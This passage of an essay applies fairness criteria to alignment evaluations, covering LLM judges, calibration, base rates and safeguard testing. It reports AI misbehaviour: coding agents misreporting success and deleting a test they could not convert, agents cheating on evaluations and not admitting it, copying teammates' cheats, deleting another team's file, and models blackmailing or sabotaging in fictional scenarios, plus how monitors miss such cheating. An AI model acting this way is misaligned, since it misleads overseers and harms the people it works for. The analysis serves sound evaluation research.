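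Committing in advance prevents opportunism, but it doesn't determine how much weight each result deserves. To decide that, the evaluator must still judge how bad each kind of mistake is, and the evidence account leaves that judgment to moral argument.

### Narayanan's challenge

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a leading textbook on fairness in machine learning, now doubts that the debate over criteria is worth having. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people", and that fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including the officials who use the algorithm and the people they judge.

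Narayanan's best evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges began using risk scores in bail decisions. White defendants benefited more than black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within the same county, black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. No test of the scores alone would predict the overall gap. As a hypothetical example, if release rates rise by 10 points in rural counties and 2 points in urban ones for both races, and 80% of white defendants and 20% of black defendants are in rural counties, release rises by 8.4 points for white defendants and 3.6 for black ones.

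He also complains that audits for bias can distract from whether a tool works at all. One product that scores job applicants from video gave much higher scores when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face. An audit for bias alone could miss this flaw. Employers use such tools mostly for low-paid jobs, such as retail and call-centre work, a pattern that an audit of a single tool cannot detect.

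Some objections don't depend on differences between groups. Even if COMPAS had treated black and white defendants identically, it might be wrong to jail people for crimes they have not yet committed. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on flawed data and with no chance to appeal. The scandal led the government to resign in 2021. Narayanan sees the lack of procedural protection as the root problem in such cases.

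A defender of measurement can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion. The Kentucky finding came from measuring release rates by race and county, so it supports measuring more of the system. The video product failed a test of validity, which is also a measurement. Narayanan credits public scrutiny of bias with some successes. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool after finding gender bias in it, and British police changed a risk tool that disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He considers such cases rare, but they show that the statistics can sometimes lead to better treatment.

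The defender can also cite the research that Narayanan recommends. In one study, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and the researchers concluded that no existing tool could identify people that dangerous. To conclude this, they needed to know how often people with the highest scores go on to commit serious crimes, which is the kind of information calibration concerns.

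Narayanan still accepts fairness measures as "diagnostics" that can reveal discrimination in the wider system, but not as constraints that a developer must satisfy. This is close to Fleisher's position and is the most defensible part of the challenge. Narayanan's essay doesn't cover generative AI, but its point about outcomes applies there too. The checker could have equal error rates in English and Swahili and still protect only English speakers if the company employs nobody who can read the flagged Swahili answers.

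### Judging the prediction and judging the decision

Kentucky's judges made different decisions from similar information, which suggests evaluating the information and the decisions separately. In *Just Machines*, Castro notes that the usual criteria describe predictions, not the outcomes of decisions based on them. Castro thinks the criteria are still relevant to fairness because people's lives depend on those decisions, but argues that neither calibration nor equal false positive rates is necessary or sufficient for fairness.

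One of Castro's cases, which Fleisher discusses, shows why the difference matters. A calibrated tool predicts which defendants will commit violent crimes while on bail, and men are much more likely to do so than women. Suppose 30% of harmless men and 10% of harmless women get a high score. If a high score leads to free anger-management counselling, some men will get help they don't need, but few people would call that unfair. If it leads to detention, harmless men are three times as likely as harmless women to be locked up. The predictions are equally good in both cases, but detention needs a much stronger justification.

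Scores can therefore be judged by their calibration, while decisions can be judged by their error rates, the harm each mistake does and who suffers it. This resolves the conflict between the criteria in principle, because a flawed decision does not necessarily mean that the prediction was flawed.

The distinction is useful only when the decision-maker can do more than apply a single threshold, for instance by investigating borderline cases or changing what happens after a flag. The checker's developer could, for example, show flagged answers with a warning instead of withholding them. The false positive rates would stay at 20% and 5%, but each false alarm would do less harm.

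The distinction can also become an excuse. The Swedish agency argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often did not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But the investigation is itself intrusive, and the model's output largely determines who undergoes it. The agency should therefore have to justify selecting someone for investigation as a decision in its own right.

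### Whether the conflict has to last

Under the theorems, an informative score can satisfy both calibration and error-rate balance only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes these conditions as two different utopias. The philosopher Otto Sahlgren is more hopeful about equal base rates, arguing in *What’s Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) that people can make fairness possible over time by working together to remove the inequalities that affect local decisions.

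Sahlgren uses a distinction from political philosophy between hard constraints, such as the laws of logic, and soft ones, such as institutions and economic conditions. The theorems are hard constraints, but no law of logic or nature requires one group to have a higher rearrest rate than another. Sahlgren also recommends models for limited local populations, where base rates may already be closer.

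The constraint can be even softer for language models, because the base rate may be the model's own error rate. If the developer in the checker example cut the underlying model's error rate in Swahili from 50% to 25%, the checker's false positive rate in Swahili would fall from 20% to 6.7% with the same predictive value and miss rate.

However, equal base rates would not guarantee that calibration and error-rate balance hold together. Hedden's two rooms had the same base rate but different error rates. Apart from cases such as perfect prediction, full calibration and error-rate balance can hold together only if the whole distribution of scores also matches. Sahlgren's programme would equalise base rates but could leave the score distributions different.

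In *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025) reply that feasibility has an important but limited role. Almost any ideal becomes feasible in a small enough setting, so it matters little that some local model could meet both criteria. A society might be fairer overall with a widely used model that meets only one. Feasibility also doesn't determine which inequalities matter. Unequal base rates between men and women may be a concern, but those between people with different shoe sizes probably are not.

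Erman and colleagues also point out that "later" could mean next year or the distant future, and that Sahlgren's argument leaves open what to do until then. They don't conclude that people should aim only for what is feasible now, since abolishing slavery once seemed infeasible too. But a court that hopes rearrest rates will converge must still decide whom to detain today, and a developer who plans to improve the Swahili model next year must still choose a threshold for the current one.

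## Choosing criteria for an alignment evaluation

In an alignment evaluation, the positive case may be a transcript (the record of what a model wrote and did) that shows deception or cheating. People can disagree about what counts as either. The labels often come from a judge, a second language model that reads the transcripts and sometimes mislabels them. Tests also tend to contain far more misbehaviour than ordinary use, because evaluators design situations to elicit it.

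Suppose a judge flags 95% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. The table compares its results on 100,000 test transcripts, half of them deceptive, with its results on 100,000 sessions of ordinary use, where one in 1,000 is deceptive.

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, flagged | 47,500 | 95 |
| Deceptive, missed | 2,500 | 5 |
| Honest, flagged | 500 | 999 |
| Honest, not flagged | 49,500 | 98,901 |
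| Positive predictive value | 99% | 9% |

In both columns, the judge flags deceptive transcripts 95 times as often as honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of deception by 95. In the test, this raises the odds from 1:1 to 95:1. In ordinary use, it raises them from 1:999 to only about 1:10. A judge that gave each flagged transcript a score of 0.99 would therefore be calibrated in the test but far too confident in ordinary use.

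The error rates carry over from the test to real use better than the predictive value does, but only if deception is as easy to recognize in real use as in the test. That is doubtful, because a staged blackmail plot is probably easier to spot than an agent leaving a failed step out of its summary.

The base rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, and real rates can be higher. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. At a base rate of 2%, about 66% of the judge's flags would be right.

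A balanced test also contains too few honest transcripts to show how a judge will do when deception is rare. If the test has 1,000 transcripts, only 500 are honest. Even if the judge flags none of those, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, if one session in 1,000 were deceptive, only 14% of the judge's flags might be right.

### How a judge's mistakes distort a measured rate

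Evaluators often report the share of transcripts that a judge flags as if it were the share that are deceptive. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between the two. If θ is the true share, then

share flagged = θ × (1 − FNR) + (1 − θ) × FPR.

In the example, the judge flags 1.09% of ordinary sessions, which is 11 times the true rate of deception. To correct for such errors, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures the judge's error rates on cases that people have also labelled. An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for θ.

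This correction works well when positive cases are common. When they are rare, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the evaluator believes that rate is 1% when it is really 1.05%, the corrected estimate is 0.15% instead of 0.1%. Having people read everything the judge flags is safer. They would read 1,094 transcripts, find 95 that are deceptive, and divide that 95 by 0.95 to account for the ones the judge missed.

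Human readers make mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how their mistakes affect a judge's measured accuracy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and the readers catch all 10 but also mislabel 2% of the honest ones. They will label about 30 transcripts deceptive. A perfect judge would flag only 10 of those, so it would seem to miss two thirds of the deception. Evaluators who know how often the readers err can correct for this, but the correction assumes that the judge and the readers err independently, which is not the case if the same plausible story misleads both.

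A judge's errors can also differ between the groups being compared, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that this biases the results. Government AI institutes examined the problem in ten languages, and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language-model judge was a promising baseline but that subtle cases still needed people. In several languages, for instance, the tested models gave a warning but then provided part of the harmful instructions. The human annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

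Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) report a more positive result in *EvilGenie*, where a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating on programming tasks in unambiguous cases. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest measuring a judge's errors separately on ambiguous cases.

The amount of cheating an audit finds also depends on how hard the auditor looks. Earlier audits of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found it in 37.1% of successful runs. Some of the gap may come from different models, and the 0.3% is a share of logs rather than of successful runs, but anyone relying on the earlier figures would have thought the problem was minor.

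The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its figures in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some attempts. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, the monitor flagged attempted cheating in 67 of GPT-5.4's 475 runs. If it caught 90% of attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of clean runs, the true number would be about 70. If it still caught 90% but wrongly flagged 3% of clean runs, the true number would be about 61, and 67 would not be a lower bound. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, so treating the figures as lower bounds is plausible. AISI also uses "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive, so these figures are not rates of deception.

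### Comparing models

A proper score on a fixed mix of tasks should be the main criterion for deciding which of several models is better. Every model is then tested on the same cases, and none can gain by withholding information from its predictions or by making the same prediction for every case.

This works best for comparing judges, since the base rate of deception is the same for all of them. When models rate their own answers, the evaluator must also give credit for right answers, because a model that gets every answer wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a perfect Brier score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a miscalibrated judge biases the rankings it produces, so the judge's calibration needs checking too.

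A test set with a fixed mix of honest and deceptive transcripts can still favor the wrong judge. A second judge might catch only 85% of deceptive transcripts but flag just 0.1% of honest ones. Both judges give yes-or-no verdicts, so each one's Brier score is the share of transcripts it gets wrong.

| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Half deceptive | One in 1,000 deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| First judge (95% caught, 1% wrongly flagged) | 3.0% | 1.0% |
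| Second judge (85% caught, 0.1% wrongly flagged) | 7.6% | 0.1% |

The first judge does better on the test, but the second does better in use unless a miss is at least 90 times as bad as a false alarm. This is a serious objection to publishing only a total. It is better to keep the mix of cases fixed, so that results from different evaluators can be compared, and to publish the results for each type of case, so that users can weight them by their own operational profiles. Zhao notes that evaluators can deliberately test failure-prone cases more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. But weighting cannot make up for a type of case that the test left out.

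### Telling users when to rely on an answer

A user who already has a model and an answer from it wants to know whether to check that answer. Calibration and ranking ability should be the main criteria, because the user needs to know how much risk remains and which answers to check first. Both should be measured on the user's own mix of tasks.

The evaluator also has to say which signal of confidence was measured. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish a model's internal probabilities, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging. A model can be calibrated in one but not another, and most users see only the text. When an agent reports that a task is "done", that is also a signal of confidence, but if it does so after every task, users can't tell which tasks need checking. Asking the agent may not help, since AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge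 their attempts to cheat.

Hardly anyone can measure calibration on their own mix of tasks, but a company can check a random sample of the model's answers. If 180 of 200 are right, the true accuracy is probably within about four percentage points of 90%. Individuals usually can't do this, so the developer has to publish figures by task type and language, with a range for users whose mix is unknown. A range is less precise than a single figure, but a single figure based on someone else's mix may be wrong for them.

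### Imposing refusals and restrictions

When a system refuses requests or suspends accounts, harmless users whom it treats as dangerous have the most reason to complain. The balance of false positives should be the main criterion because it compares how often this happens in each group. A combined score does not make that comparison. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. That is a sensible basis for comparing models, but an overall figure cannot show whether harmless requests in Swahili get most of the refusals.

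Even with perfect balance, most suspensions can be unjustified when misuse is rare. A company that suspended every account the first judge flagged might have a false positive rate of 1% in every language. If one session in 1,000 were bad, 91% of the suspensions in each language would be unjustified. A company could also reach perfect balance by suspending more harmless English speakers.

The company can avoid both problems by starting with a limit on the rate of wrongful suspensions instead of with equality between groups. It would set the limit based on the harm that errors cause, and apply it to every group. If the groups' rates differ but all stay below the limit, the company should investigate the difference, since it might come from harder cases or from a neglected language. If no threshold meets the limit without missing too much abuse, the company can make the consequence of a flag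 milder, for example by having a person review the case before any suspension. It should also report missed abuse by group, because the victims of abuse belong to groups too.

### Approving a release

When a release depends on a safeguard that must catch nearly every dangerous action, the main criterion should be an upper bound on the miss rate in the setting where the safeguard performs worst. An average miss rate is too weak a standard, because a safeguard that works in English but fails in Telugu can still have a low average. An upper bound also accounts for how much evidence there is. Zero misses in 20 dangerous cases is compatible with a true miss rate of 14%.

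To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard misses fewer than 1% of dangerous cases, an evaluator needs to test it on 299 such cases and find no misses. Requiring the safeguard to pass this test in every setting seems unreasonable, because even an excellent safeguard would usually fail. One that misses only 0.1% of cases would pass a single test 74% of the time, but if it were tested in ten languages, it would pass all ten tests only 5% of the time, and the developer would reject it the other 95%.

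The evaluator can fix this by testing more cases. With 773 cases in each language, the evaluator can allow three misses and still conclude that the miss rate is below 1%. The same safeguard would then pass in all ten languages about 92% of the time. This takes 7,730 dangerous cases, which is expensive but may be proportionate to a grave harm. The developer also needs to limit false positives, because a safeguard could avoid every miss by blocking everything.

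A developer may instead want to show that the model itself rarely misbehaves. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) explains how to test a failure rate against a limit with an imperfect judge, by converting the limit into a share of flags:

limit on flags = FPR + (1 − FNR − FPR) × limit on failures.

With a limit of 0.1%, the first judge must flag fewer than 1.094% of transcripts. It would flag 1% by mistake even if the model never failed. Reliably telling those two rates apart takes more than 70,000 transcripts, even if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly. Reading the flagged transcripts by hand is again the better method.

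A bound on the failure rate doesn't cover kinds of failure that are absent from the test. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to support acceptance, and compares the first to driving practice and the second to a driving exam. A release needs both, because fault-finding identifies the dangerous cases that belong in the acceptance test, which then estimates how often the safeguard misses them.

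### One cheating rate from 25 scenarios

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It reports a single cheating rate for each of 20 models. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

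The rates are good evidence for broad comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, and false alarms probably can't either. Even if every flagged Astra run were a false alarm, the labeling method would have wrongly flagged only about 0.8% of Astra's clean runs, although it could be less accurate for other models.

Smaller differences between models are much less certain. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% is just outside that interval, but it is also uncertain. Comparing the two models scenario by scenario might separate them, because both face the same scenarios. Small labelling errors also matter for a model near the top. If the method wrongly flagged 1% of clean runs, a model that never cheated would score worse than Astra.

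Readers also can't infer much about any one kind of work from the average. An agent that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has the same 4% average as an agent that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. Someone whose work resembles that one scenario should avoid the first agent but might accept the second. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data by environment, so readers can look for such patterns. But five runs of a variant without cheating are compatible with a true cheating rate of up to 45%, so they are far from enough evidence to approve a release where cheating could do grave harm.

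The cheating rate at a particular company could also differ from the measured rate. If only 2% of its tasks offered a shortcut like those in the scenarios, a 4.1% rate would mean cheating on about 0.08% of all tasks. Other conditions could raise or lower the rate. Kouremetis reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% by changing the instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. A low rate for agents working alone is therefore weak evidence that they would rarely cheat in a team.

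The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that the rate of cheating could be a sign of larger problems. This view has some support, since Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Frequent cheating on ordinary tasks is a good reason to keep an agent away from important ones, but rare cheating does not show that an agent is safe there. Models also rank differently on different hazards. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's but were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

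### When training resembles the test

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. An Anthropic experiment reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. It used older Claude models and fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of runs.

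The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data, to about 1%. They also tried training on a small, quite different set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This training worked as well on the test with a twenty-eighth of the data.

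The two methods would have tied on a leaderboard based on the test, but they differed in separate audits. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment.

The same 1% score can be strong or weak evidence of good behaviour, depending on how the model reached it. Suppose that 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of badly behaved ones would score below 3% without training on cases similar to those in the evaluation. A low score then multiplies the odds that a model is well behaved by nine. If such training brings 90% of the badly behaved models below 3% as well, a low score does not change the odds. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

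The exception for narrow faults is reasonable. If the only concern is one known trick for getting round a model's rules, training against that trick fixes the problem the test measures. The blackmail scenarios are different because they are meant to represent a much wider range of behaviour.

The result is limited because it comes from older models and the developer ran both the training and the audits. The researchers also tried many versions of their training data, so the best version's score on the scenarios is probably slightly too high. An audit loses value for the same reason once developers repeatedly use it to choose between training methods. In later Anthropic research, agents altered records and mislabelled transcripts in other simulated workplaces, despite the progress on the original blackmail tests. An evaluator comparing models should therefore ask what each one was trained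 on, and give more weight to cases that don't resemble any of it.

### A procedure for evaluators

To avoid picking the convenient criterion afterwards, an evaluator should write down the following before the test:

1. The decision, and what will happen if the model fails.
2. What counts as a positive case, who labels it, and how to treat debatable ones.
3. The groups, tasks or languages to check separately, and the base rate expected in each.
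4. The cost of each kind of error, and the criterion and limit that follow from it.
5. The number of cases, which must be large enough for the model to pass or fail.
6. The other criteria to report, and the result that would reverse the judgment.

Suppose a company wants an agent to process refunds in English and Swahili without supervision. The positive case is a refund that the agent reports as paid when it is not, which staff can check against the payment records. A false report costs the company and its customer about 100 times as much as having a person check the refund, so unsupervised work makes sense only if fewer than 1% of reports are false. For each language, the company decides to check 773 random reports and allow at most three false ones.

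It finds two false reports in English and nine in Swahili. The agent can work alone in English, while staff keep checking the Swahili refunds. The company also reports the combined rate of 0.7%, which would have looked acceptable by itself. It includes how often the agent wrongly refused a valid claim in each language and whether the agent's stated confidence distinguished the false reports from the true ones. A large gap in wrongful refusals between the languages would not change the decision about supervision, but it would be a separate problem for the company to fix.

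The plan also lists the results that would change the decision. If the developer improves the agent and a fresh sample of 773 Swahili reports contains three or fewer false ones, the checks on Swahili refunds can stop. Staff will keep checking 300 random English reports a month, and supervision will resume if they find seven or more false ones in a month. If the true rate of false reports were 1%, that would happen in only about 3% of months.
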